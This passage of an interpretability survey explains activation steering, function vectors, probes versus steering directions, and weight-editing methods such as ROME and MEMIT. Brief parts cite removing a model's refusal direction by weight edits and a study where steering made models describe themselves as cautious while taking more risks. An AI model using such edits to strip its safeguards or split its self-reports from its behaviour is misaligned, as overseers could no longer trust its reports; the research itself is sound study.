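Function vectors with roughly the original settings did so in 20% of combinations, and task vectors in 35%. Searching over the number of heads and the strength of the function vector raised the function vectors' share to 52%. Even after this search, almost a quarter of the combinations failed to reach half of the five-example accuracy. These figures are generous because they use the best layer for each combination.

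The search also showed that a small set of heads isn't always enough. For capital cities in Mistral 7B v0.3, the function vector had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Translating out of English generally needed more heads than translating into it. Further training after pretraining tended to help function vectors but hurt task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural feature that explained the differences between models.

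A model's existing ability explains some of the variation. Nadaf found that steering worked better on tasks the model could already do to some extent without examples, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. On the task of naming a word's category, such as "fruit" for "apple", accuracy with steering was 90.2% for the base version of Gemma 2 9B and 8.5% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. These results support the view that function vectors select abilities a model already has rather than teach it new ones.

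### Tasks that one vector cannot capture

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that most studies of function vectors have used tasks that are easy to infer and need only one token of output. There are theoretical reasons to expect trouble with other tasks. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a task vector acts like a single example blended from the examples in the prompt.

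In a simplified transformer with linear attention, two examples (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) lead to a prediction for query q proportional to

y₁(x₁·q) + y₂(x₂·q)

If x₁ and x₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, the query x₁ gives y₁ and the query x₂ gives y₂. Blending the examples with equal weights gives

(y₁ + y₂)((x₁ + x₂)·q)

which is y₁ + y₂ for both queries. Every output of the blend is a multiple of one vector, so the map has rank one. Dong and colleagues designed tasks that no rank-one map can solve, and task vectors failed on them in real language models, as predicted. The success with antonyms suggests that the limit is less strict when a model's weights already contain the mapping and the vector only has to select it.

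Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, trace another limit to attention. Let w be the share of a head's attention that falls on tokens outside the examples, u′ the head's output if it could not see the examples, and b what it retrieves from them. Then its actual output is exactly

u = wu′ + b

The examples therefore add something to the head's output and scale down the rest, but a fixed vector supplies only the addition. A task operator saves average values of w and b for every head and several types of position, then applies both to a new prompt. Because w multiplies the current u′, the size of the edit depends on the query. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-8B. GSM8K and MATH500 are sets of math problems.

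| Task | No examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.0% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
| Uppercasing | 0.0% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reversing a list | 0.0% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Removing duplicates | 0.0% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K | 58.8% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 78.6% | 90.8% |
| MATH500 | 19.0% | 26.0% | 22.4% | 50.6% | 61.2% |

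Scaling explains only part of the improvement. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the operator reversed lists with 39.1% accuracy when it acted at all positions, but only 7.8% when it acted just on the fixed wording of the prompt, even with scaling. Most of the gain therefore came from also editing the positions of the list and the answer. Xiong and colleagues also tried an operator that only added vectors, and it scored zero on uppercasing. An ordinary function vector scored 94.5% on that task in the same model, so the zero is due to how they built the additive version, not to a limit on addition itself.

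*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) also found that position matters. Replacing the activation at one position never transferred the task, although a probe could identify the task perfectly. Replacing the activations at several positions together, about 30% of the way through the model, transferred it 96% of the time. The paper suggests that earlier methods succeeded because averaging over prompts captures information spread across positions. This can't be the whole explanation, since Hendel and colleagues copied a single activation from a single prompt.

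## Why the best direction to read is often not the best to write

A probe for a concept should respond only to that concept, and a steering vector should change only that concept. Sometimes no single vector can do both, so the direction found by training a probe may not be the best one to add to the residual stream, although researchers often use it to steer the model.

In the truth example from the section on probes, h = (s + n, n), where s is the signal (truth) and n is the noise (the unrelated feature). The best direction for reading s is (1, −1), because it cancels n, but the model writes s along (1, 0).

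For example, let s = 1 and n = 3, so that h = (4, 3). Adding (2, 0) gives (6, 3), which raises s to 3 and leaves n unchanged. Adding the reader, (1, −1), gives (5, 2). The reading is again 5 − 2 = 3, but n has fallen from 3 to 2. If n were the formality of the text, the edit would also have made the text more casual.

The probe's score can't reveal this problem, because adding w raises the score more than adding any other vector of the same length. In the example, a shorter vector along w raised the score as much as (2, 0) did. An experimenter who judged steering by this score would therefore prefer the vector with the side effect.

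### Filters and patterns

The general argument comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagined one sensor that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second sensor from the first, so it gives both equally large weights. Because the second sensor gets a large weight despite recording no brain signal, a surgeon who used the weights to locate brain function could cut in the wrong place.

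They call the reading vector w a filter and the vector a, along which the signal appears in the data, a pattern. They proved that a filter determines its pattern:

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. If s and n are uncorrelated and have variances 1 and 4, Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Then Σ(1, −1) = (1, 0) and wᵀΣw = 1, so the formula recovers the direction along which the model writes the signal.

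For a concept with two values, the covariance-corrected difference of means is a filter and the plain difference of means is its pattern. LEACE reads along the filter and writes along the pattern. Park and colleagues' causal inner product also converts a probe into a steering vector, but they estimated it from the unembedding, not from activations.

### Testing probes as steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses along a continuous family of directions:

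w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Σ_W is the within-group covariance and I is the identity matrix. A small λ applies most of the covariance correction, and a very large λ gives the plain difference of means. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A direction could seem to steer better only because it disturbs the model more, so they set each direction's strength so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

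In 59 of 60 combinations of concept, model and layer, the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means than the best probes were. But the difference of means was not always the best choice. For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes had a 27 to 56% stronger effect, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B for prompts with conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the activations scored 0.156 when used for steering, while the average of four probes, each trained on a different conflict, scored 0.530. Steering with another probe seemed to reach 0.276 at one setting, but 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops.

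A probe's confidence on an individual input may not predict whether steering will work on that input. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, found a correlation of −0.002 between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering. About 88% of the signal that distinguished the errors overlapped with information the model needed for the task.

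### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small edit into three factors. Let J be the Jacobian that describes how a change in the activation changes the token scores. Let r have a 1 for every token that expresses the concept, such as "cannot" for refusal, and a 0 for every other token. Adding a small vector v then changes the total probability of the concept's tokens by approximately

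Cov(r, Jv) = σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

where the covariance, standard deviations σ and correlation weight each token by its current probability.

- Capacity, σ(Jv), measures how much v changes the token scores relative to one another.
- Responsiveness, σ(r), measures how easily the concept's probability can change in this context. It equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is that probability, so it is 0.5 when P is 50% but only 0.01 when P is 0.01%.
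- Alignment, Corr(r, Jv), measures whether v favours the concept's tokens over others. If it is negative, v suppresses the concept.

Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The output was sensitive mainly to a small set of directions, typically the equivalent of 23 to 47, and the set changed with the context. Difference-of-means directions had 26.4% more capacity than linear probes.

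When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the sensitive directions, median steering performance improved by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. Apparently, many directions detect a concept almost equally well, and ordinary probe training doesn't favour the ones that later layers use. An accurate probe may therefore be a poor steering vector, so researchers have to test it on the behaviour they want to change and check for side effects.

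### Features that detect and features that steer

Sparse autoencoder features show the same mismatch. Researchers usually choose a feature from the texts that activate it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the logit lens associates most strongly with the feature's output vector. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how strongly the model favours a token from the list after the feature is amplified on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".

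In Gemma 2 models, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it had no useful effect until the model began to repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent text about hair. Input scores were generally high in early layers, and output scores in late ones.

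Selecting features by output score improved steering on AxBench. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, features with an output score of at least 0.1 averaged 0.546 out of 2, compared with the 0.191 Wu and colleagues reported for sparse autoencoders. But Arad and colleagues got 0.293 when they repeated the test without selecting features, so selection accounts for only part of the gain. The 0.546 average also excludes every concept whose feature fell below the 0.1 threshold. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it.

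A feature's connections to later features can help predict its effect. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two features in an Anthropic model that both responded to green-related text and promoted green-related tokens. Both were active when the model answered a question about the colour of grass, but only suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red". The first feature was connected to later features for colour names, including one for saying "green". The second was connected to features for the numerical codes that web pages use for colours, and suppressing it changed the answer when the question asked for the code for green.

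They then had Claude Opus 4.7 predict which of three to five similar features would steer the answer, in 10 such groups. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it was given only the texts that activated each feature. Adding each feature's connections improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the tokens each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. The predictions were still poor, and the sample was small.

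### Steering without a readable answer

In April 2026, Nadaf looked for the opposite mismatch, between what function vectors can make a model do and what the logit lens can read. The study covered 12 tasks, from antonyms to spelling words backwards, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each task had eight templates, which gave 56 ways to move a vector from one template to another, or 4,032 across all tasks and models.

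Nadaf called a task steerable if adding the function vector led to the right answer more than 10% of the time. A task was decodable if, without the function vector, the logit lens at the best layer put the correct token in its top ten for more than 10% of queries. The table counts the 72 combinations of task and model.

| | Steerable | Not steerable |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | 58 | 3 |
| Not decodable | 10 | 1 |

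Nadaf expected to find decodable tasks that the vectors could not steer, but found only three. In two of them, the task was to reverse a sentence's sentiment. Nadaf tested only whether the lens could distinguish positive from negative on this task, so the 10% threshold was very easy to reach.

One of the largest gaps among the ten opposite cases was for capital cities in the base version of Llama. Steering reached 88%, but the lens recovered the answer for at most 5.6% of queries. The vector worked best at layer 4 of 32, while readable answers, when there were any, usually appeared near the end of the model.

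Part of the gap comes from how Nadaf measured it. At the last layer, the logit lens shows the model's output, so if the lens fails at every layer without the vector, the model was not about to give the answer. The vector may have started a computation that was not running before. The scoring was also stricter for the lens, which had to find the answer as the very next token, while steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens.

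Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, adding the vector for the colours of objects raised the share of readable answers from 1.2% to 91.8%. For capital cities in the base version of Llama, the share never exceeded 7.8%.

Two further checks used stronger decoders. One was a simplified tuned lens that rescales and shifts each entry of the activation separately. It left 13 of its 14 starting cases unreadable (the main table has 10 cases). Because this lens cannot mix entries, it could miss an answer stored along directions that the unembedding doesn't read.

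The other decoder was a nonlinear probe with 1,024 hidden units, which Nadaf tested on words it had not seen in training. To count as a success, it had to beat a control probe trained on shuffled answers, and it succeeded in 5 of the 10 cases. On the task of naming a word's first letter in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the probe ranked the correct letter in its top ten 91.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the control.

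The other five cases do not show that the answer was missing from the activations. Three of them involve the colours of objects. The data contain only about eight colours, so a probe can put them all in its top ten without using any information about the object, and the control scored 88 to 99%. The probe also missed answers that were clearly present. For plurals in the base version of Gemma, it found none, while the logit lens found 80%.

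The counts also depend on the 10% threshold. With a threshold of 20%, the accuracies in the study's appendix would give 20 cases that are steerable but not decodable. One of the ten cases, naming a word's category in the base version of Llama, has a steering accuracy of 40% in the appendix but 8.5% in the main results, which is below the 10% threshold. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the answers were short. Larger models might store answers in a form closer to what the unembedding reads.

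### Many vectors with one effect

Two vectors have the same effect if they differ only in parts that no later layer reads (see the section on steering). Such parts seem to be common. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* tested 50 random directions perpendicular to each steering vector and found that they had little effect on their own.

Perpendicular vectors can also each produce the same behavior. Nadaf cites an experiment that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all made a model write code. It is unlikely that they all worked by containing a little of a single "code" direction. The squared cosines between one direction and any set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so with 800 vectors the typical cosine is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A vector with that cosine would have to be about 28 times as long as one that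 points straight along the "code" direction to push equally far along it. The vectors in the experiment were only about three times as long as the one the search started from.

These vectors may not be directions that the model normally uses. The search trained them to reproduce the original vector's effect on later layers, and they stopped working when shortened to the original's length. They could work by producing activations that never occur on ordinary text, as with the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described.

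Similarity between vectors also poorly predicts their effects. When Nadaf moved function vectors from one template to another, the cosine similarity between the two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1% of the variation in accuracy beyond what the task explained.

A successful edit therefore shows only that later layers respond to the added vector, not where the model stores the concept. Those layers may respond the same way to hundreds of other vectors. Methods that locate facts in a model's weights have a similar problem, since the best place to edit a fact is often not where these methods locate it.

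### Self-reported and actual risk-taking

The examples used to build a vector can also determine which outputs it changes. In a study of risk-taking, Kocielnik and colleagues built some vectors from personality descriptions, such as "seeks thrills and adventure", and others from the model's own choices in two games, one about how many cards to turn over and the other about how far to inflate a balloon. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors.

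| Source of the vector | Changed behaviour | Changed self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Personality descriptions | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 tests | Weakly and inconsistently |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

Only the vectors from instructions seemed to change both, but much of their effect on behaviour came from shortcuts such as a preference for large numbers. After the researchers projected out 12 directions for these shortcuts, 32% of the effect remained, compared with 74% for the vectors from the model's own choices.

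The vectors that changed behaviour and those that changed self-reports were nearly perpendicular. Vectors of one kind kept 92 to 102% of their effect after the researchers removed any overlap with the other kind. The researchers could also combine the two with opposite signs, so that a model described itself as more cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse. This worked in 69 to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

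However, a vector built from the model's choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so the results don't show a general direction for actual risk-taking.

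## Weight edits as reading and writing directions

A change to a model's weights can perform the same operation as a steering vector, but it is permanent, whereas the vector acts only while someone adds it during a run. Many weight edits read one direction of a matrix's input and write one direction to its output. Designing such an edit therefore means choosing a direction to read, as with a probe, and a direction to write, as with a steering vector.

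### Exact equivalences

An MLP block ends by multiplying its neuron activations m by an output matrix W. If the block also has a bias b, a constant vector that it adds to every output, it writes Wm + b to the residual stream. Raising the bias by αv gives

Wm + (b + αv) = (Wm + b) + αv

Adding αv to a block's output bias is exactly the same as steering with αv just after the block at every position. Llama models have no such bias, but an engineer can add one. A bias can't reproduce steering at selected positions, such as Turner and colleagues' additions at the start of a text.

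Removing a unit direction v from the block's output is also a weight edit. The new matrix is

W − v(vᵀW)

Multiplying the row vector vᵀW by the input to W gives the amount the block would write along v, and the edit subtracts that amount. For example, let v = (1, 0) and let W have rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). Then vᵀW = (2, 1), and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). For the input (1, 1), the original output is (3, 3) and the edited output is (0, 3). The edit subtracts the column v times the row vᵀW from W, so the change has rank one.

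A rank-one edit can also act like a bias. The edit ukᵀ adds (k·x)u for an input x, so if k·x is nearly the same for all inputs, the edit adds nearly the same vector every time. This may be why fine-tuning with LoRA's low-rank matrices sometimes had almost the same effect as adding a constant steering vector.

### Where the equivalences fail

Removing v from one block's output leaves everything that the embedding and the other blocks write along v. Clearing v from the whole stream requires editing every matrix that writes to the stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and the result matches projecting v out at every layer and position. The match is exact only if the blocks' outputs go straight into the stream. Recent Gemma models first normalise each output and multiply its entries by learned scales, which can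 reintroduce a component along v.

Editing a single block's output matrix W generally can't remove v from the stream after that block, because the skip connection carries the old stream past the block without applying W.

The equivalence fails for vectors added before a block, because the block applies nonlinear functions. Suppose a neuron's activation equals its reading when the reading is positive and is zero otherwise, and steering raises the reading by 2. A reading of 1 becomes 3, so the activation rises by 2, but a reading of −3 becomes −1, so the activation stays at zero. The effect on the block's output therefore depends on the text, so no constant bias on that output can reproduce it.

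For a single input, however, an exact match is always possible. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, consider an instruction that shifts the input of an MLP block from a to a + δ. Without the instruction, one can replace the block's first matrix W with

W + Wδaᵀ/‖a‖²

because multiplying this by a gives W(a + δ). A bias of δ on the block's output supplies the part of the shift that would have travelled along the skip connection. But the edit depends on a, so it has to change at every token. A permanent edit must give the right output for one input while changing the outputs for others as little as possible.

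### Writing one fact with ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) solved this problem for facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the output matrix W of an MLP block as a store of keys and values. A key is the vector of neuron activations at some position, and its value is the vector the block writes there.

Let k\* be the key for a subject and v\* the value that would produce the new fact. Let the columns of K be keys from ordinary text, whose values should stay the same. ROME chooses the change ΔW that minimises

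‖ΔW K‖² subject to (W + ΔW)k\* = v\*

With C = KKᵀ, setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives ΔW C = Λk\*ᵀ for some vector Λ, so ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. The constraint determines Λ. Writing q = C⁻¹k\* for the read direction and r = v\* − Wk\* for the missing part of the value, the solution is

ΔW = r qᵀ/(q·k\*)

For any key k, the edited block therefore adds an extra

[(q·k)/(q·k\*)] r

The factor in brackets is 1 when k = k\* and ideally near 0 for unrelated keys, so the edit detects one key and adds one vector in response.

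The matrix C makes the detector more selective. Suppose k\* = (2, 1), and the first neuron is active on most texts while the second is rarely active. Suppose also that C has 16 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, reflecting this difference. Then q = (0.125, 1) and q·k\* = 1.25. An unrelated text with the key (2, 0) gets a factor of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. Reading along k\* would give 4/5 = 0.8, because the detector would respond strongly to the common neuron.

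Meng and colleagues illustrate the method by moving the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, to Paris:

1. Choose a layer. They used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject's embeddings with noise and then restores one internal state at a time to see which states bring back the right answer. In GPT-2-XL the strongest MLP effects were in the middle layers, at the subject's last token.
2. Find the key. Run the model on "Space Needle" after various short random texts, save the 6,400 neuron activations at the last token of the name, and average them.
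3. Find the value. Use gradient descent to find a block output at that token that makes the model complete "The Space Needle is located in" with "Paris". A penalty keeps its predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the tower remains a tower.
4. Compute ΔW from the formula and add it to the output matrix.

When the edited model processes a question about the Space Needle, the key at the end of the name is close to k\*, so the block adds almost all of r. Attention heads can carry this information to the end of the prompt, where the model outputs "Paris". Another Seattle landmark should have a different key, so the block should add little of r.

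The value is much like a trained steering vector, and ROME adds a linear detector that determines when to use it. The edit changes about 10 million weights, but 8,000 numbers specify it: 6,400 for the read direction and 1,600 for the write direction.

On a set of counterfactual edits to GPT-2-XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for every edited prompt and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For related subjects whose answer should not have changed, the old answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases after the edit, compared with 78.1% before.

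### Thousands of facts

The side effects of ROME accumulate over repeated edits. Suppose each edit's factor on unrelated keys is about 0.02, with random signs, and the vectors r point in unrelated directions. After 10,000 edits, the total disturbance is about √10,000 × 0.02 = 2 times the size of one intended change.

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), solves for many facts together. Let the columns of K₁ be the new keys and those of R the vectors still missing from their values. The least-squares solution is

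ΔW = R K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C, the same matrix as before but with a weight that the experimenter sets, penalises changes to old values. For a single fact, this is the ROME edit multiplied by s/(1 + s), with s = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*. In the two-neuron example s is 1.25, so MEMIT would take about 56% of ROME's step and accept a less exact new value in return for less disturbance. It also spreads each change over several layers. With 10,000 edits in GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases with MEMIT and 50.2%, about chance, with ROME.

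MEMIT penalises changes to old values, while *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) aims to prevent them. It restricts the read directions to the null space of the old keys, which contains the directions along which the reading is zero for all of those keys. For example, if the old keys all have a third entry of 0 and k\* = (2, 1, 0.1), the edit can read along (0, 0, 1). It must then multiply a reading of 0.1 by 10, which also amplifies any noise in the reading. Real keys vary a little in every direction, so the method treats directions with very little variation as null. Adding this restriction to earlier editing methods improved them by more than a third on average.

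*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (2025) identifies another problem with repeated editing. Methods like MEMIT and AlphaEdit made the norms of the edited matrices grow disproportionately, so the edited layers wrote longer vectors and had more influence on the stream. Limiting this growth and stopping the search for each value earlier allowed 10,000 successive edits without reducing the model's performance on other tasks.

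### Editing does not reveal where a fact is

ROME's use of causal tracing suggests that an edit works best where the model stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by comparing tracing results with the success of edits at different layers. Once they accounted for the layer being edited, the tracing result for an individual fact added almost nothing to their predictions of whether the edit would succeed. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little effect.

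One possible explanation is that the stream is additive, so an edit only needs to write a vector that outweighs the old answer, and several layers can do that. Removing the old answer could be much harder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

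Editing a fact should also change the model's answers about what follows from it. If the Space Needle is in Paris, its visitors pay in euros. *CaKE* (2025) found that methods such as MEMIT often fail on questions that combine the edited fact with another one, because edits to a few layers don't reach all the pathways the model uses for such reasoning. ROME's formula suggests one way this can happen. Its detector responds to a key at the subject's name in a particular layer. If a question describes the Space Needle without naming it, the model may identify the tower only in later layers, after the stream has passed the detector.

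Evaluations can hide such failures. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested edits on real question-answering data and had the models write their own answers. The edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier papers. The results differed mainly because the earlier tests gave the model the correct answer's preceding tokens at every step, which revealed both the answer's content and its length. After 1,000 successive edits, existing methods failed almost completely.

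Mazzawi and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to wording. To make their edits permanent in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, they averaged the shifts δ over examples to get a bias, and fitted one matrix edit to all the examples by least squares. The formula for the matrix edit is nearly the same as MEMIT's, but without C.

| Task | Instruction in the prompt | Instruction in the weights |
|---|---|---|
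| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recalling 8 invented pairs | 100% | 99% |
| Recalling 32 invented pairs | 100% | 91% |

Accuracy on invented pairs fell much further when the test questions used a different template from the examples. The detector had apparently learned some of the form of the example prompts as well as their subject.

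### Steering compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually changes many matrices at once. In March 2026, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how close steering can come to it. Most recent models use gated MLP blocks:

MLP(h) = W_d m, with m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h

Here φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Let a_g = W_g h and a_u = W_u h. If steering adds a small Δh before the block, the output changes by approximately

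W_d[φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

If fine-tuning makes small changes to the three matrices, the output changes by approximately

(ΔW_d)m + W_d[φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

The brackets have the same structure, but the term (ΔW_d)m has no counterpart in the first formula. ROME's edit consists entirely of this term. Steering after the block can add it, because any vector added there goes directly into the residual stream.

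A single shift Δh in the input h generally cannot reproduce the changes that the weight edits ΔW_g and ΔW_u make to W_g h and W_u h. It would have to satisfy both W_g Δh = (ΔW_g)h and W_u Δh = (ΔW_u)h. Each equation has one condition per neuron, and a block has several times as many neurons as Δh has entries.

Adila and colleagues recommend steering after the skip connection has rejoined the block's output. There, the edit acts on what attention and earlier layers wrote as well as on the MLP's output, which accounted for only 40 to 70% of the total size in the model they measured. They steer with a small trained function of the activation, so the effect differs for each input. On average across tasks and models, this method came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training only 0.04% as many parameters. The result doesn't extend to steering with a single constant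 vector.

Each method can still do things that the other can't. In a one-dimensional version of Adila and colleagues' example, the base model computes x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Its slope is 1 for negative inputs and 2 for positive ones. Fine-tuning the block's output gives x + αF(x), which can change the slope for positive inputs but leaves it at 1 for negative ones. Linear steering after the skip connection gives β(x + F(x)), so the slope for positive inputs is always twice the slope for negative ones. Neither method alone can produce the absolute value of x, which has slope −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, but together they can produce it as −x + 2F(x).

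Training the two together on real tasks improved on the better single method by up to 3.8%. At first both parts learned nearly the same thing, which gave little benefit, so Adila and colleagues added a constraint that keeps the two parts' directions perpendicular.

### From behaviours to weight changes

Fierro and Roger treat whole fine-tunings as vectors in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a paper at ICLR 2026. Their method, contrastive weight steering, fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show the opposite. If θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two copies and θ those of the original, the edited model has the weights

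θ + α(θ₊ − θ₋)

As with a difference of means, the subtraction cancels changes that both copies share, such as the format of the training answers. In tests on sycophancy and misaligned behaviour, the weight edit often worked better on unfamiliar prompts than activation steering did, up to the point where the edit damaged the model's general abilities. Although the edit is linear in the weights, doubling its scale α need not double the change in behaviour. If the edit adds αA to one matrix and αB to the next, their product contains a term α²BA, which quadruples when α doubles.

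Steer2Edit starts from a steering vector and involves no training. Sun and colleagues compute a vector v from the outputs of each attention or MLP block, then edit the output weights W of single attention heads and neurons by λukᵀ. The three parts come from separate arguments:

- The write direction u must point along v, since otherwise the edit would change the output in other directions too.
- The read direction k is Wᵀv, scaled to length 1. With this choice, the edit is largest on the inputs for which the component already writes the most along v.
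- The strength λ depends on g, the cosine between v and the component's output for its average input. It is zero if |g| is below a threshold t, and otherwise (|g| − t)/c with the sign of g, where c limits the size of the edits.

For example, if t and c are both 0.1, components with g = 0.3, 0.05 and −0.2 get strengths of 2, 0 and −1. The edit strengthens components that write along v, weakens those that write against it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

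Sun and colleagues report that, with other abilities held equal, Steer2Edit outperformed the best steering method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. Steer2Edit requires no training, whereas contrastive weight steering requires two training runs. However, Steer2Edit can only rescale what the existing components write along a known direction, while contrastive weight steering can also change what a component responds to.

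*SWEET* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares Steer2Edit with steering and a third method on a different problem. Reasoning models often fail when a maths question includes irrelevant information. SWEET computes directions associated with this failure from 20 pairs of questions with and without such distractions. It then uses the projection W − v(vᵀW) to remove these directions from the output weights of the attention heads and neurons that contribute most to them. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of questions for two DeepSeek models.

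| Method | 32B, distracted | 32B, original | 8B, distracted | 8B, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 66.4% | 75.4% | 46.1% | 60.0% |
| Steering | 70.5% | 75.5% | 52.7% | 63.2% |
| Steer2Edit | 71.0% | 76.9% | 56.4% | 65.4% |
| SWEET | 75.7% | 78.1% | 61.5% | 63.3% |

Steer2Edit's advantage over plain steering is small for the larger model. SWEET did better than Steer2Edit on distracted problems, but the comparison may favour SWEET because Fu and colleagues designed it for this task and had to adapt Steer2Edit.

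### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model

A language model can also design the edit. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (November 2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics by changing its weights without gradient-based training. Before the edit, the small model looped so often that 93% of its answers on MATH-500 reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

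The edit used the loop direction that Astra had computed from its synthetic texts (see the section on steering), here called u. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, writes out the arithmetic. Each neuron j in an MLP block has an output vector wⱼ, a column of the output matrix. Astra replaced selected columns with

wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

With α = 1, this is the projection that SWEET uses. Astra chose α = 6, so a neuron that used to write an amount a along u now writes −5a. If mⱼ is the neuron's activation, the edit changes the block's output by

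−α [Σ (u·wⱼ)mⱼ] u, summed over the selected neurons

The direction is fixed and the amount depends on the activations, so ZhiW describes the edit as a special case of context-dependent steering. Training the vector that determines the amount, while keeping u fixed, improved the results further.

Astra chose these settings based on its own tests on training problems. All the edits in the table apply to layers 15 and 19.

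| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All neurons, α = 1 | 33% |
| All neurons, α = 2 | 43% |
| All neurons, α = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

Finding u took 15 minutes, while choosing the neurons and the strength took about eight hours. Barry replaced this search with a linear program. Let p be the read vector, with one number per neuron, so that the edit adds (p·m)u. The program minimises the sum of the absolute values of p's entries, with penalties for breaking two requirements:

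p·m ≤ −δ on tokens inside a loop

|p·m| ≤ ε on tokens from productive reasoning

Minimising absolute values sets most entries to exactly zero, so solving the program also determines which neurons to use. The program took about a minute to solve and needed only eight neurons per layer. On the same MATH-500 test, Barry's version scored 51.7% and Astra's 50.9%.

Barry also tried a direction from the small model's own outputs and still reached 47.8%, but ZhiW found that directions from real outputs worked substantially worse than Astra's. The results may differ because Barry's program also searches for a read vector that leaves productive tokens unaffected, which may compensate for a less precise write direction.

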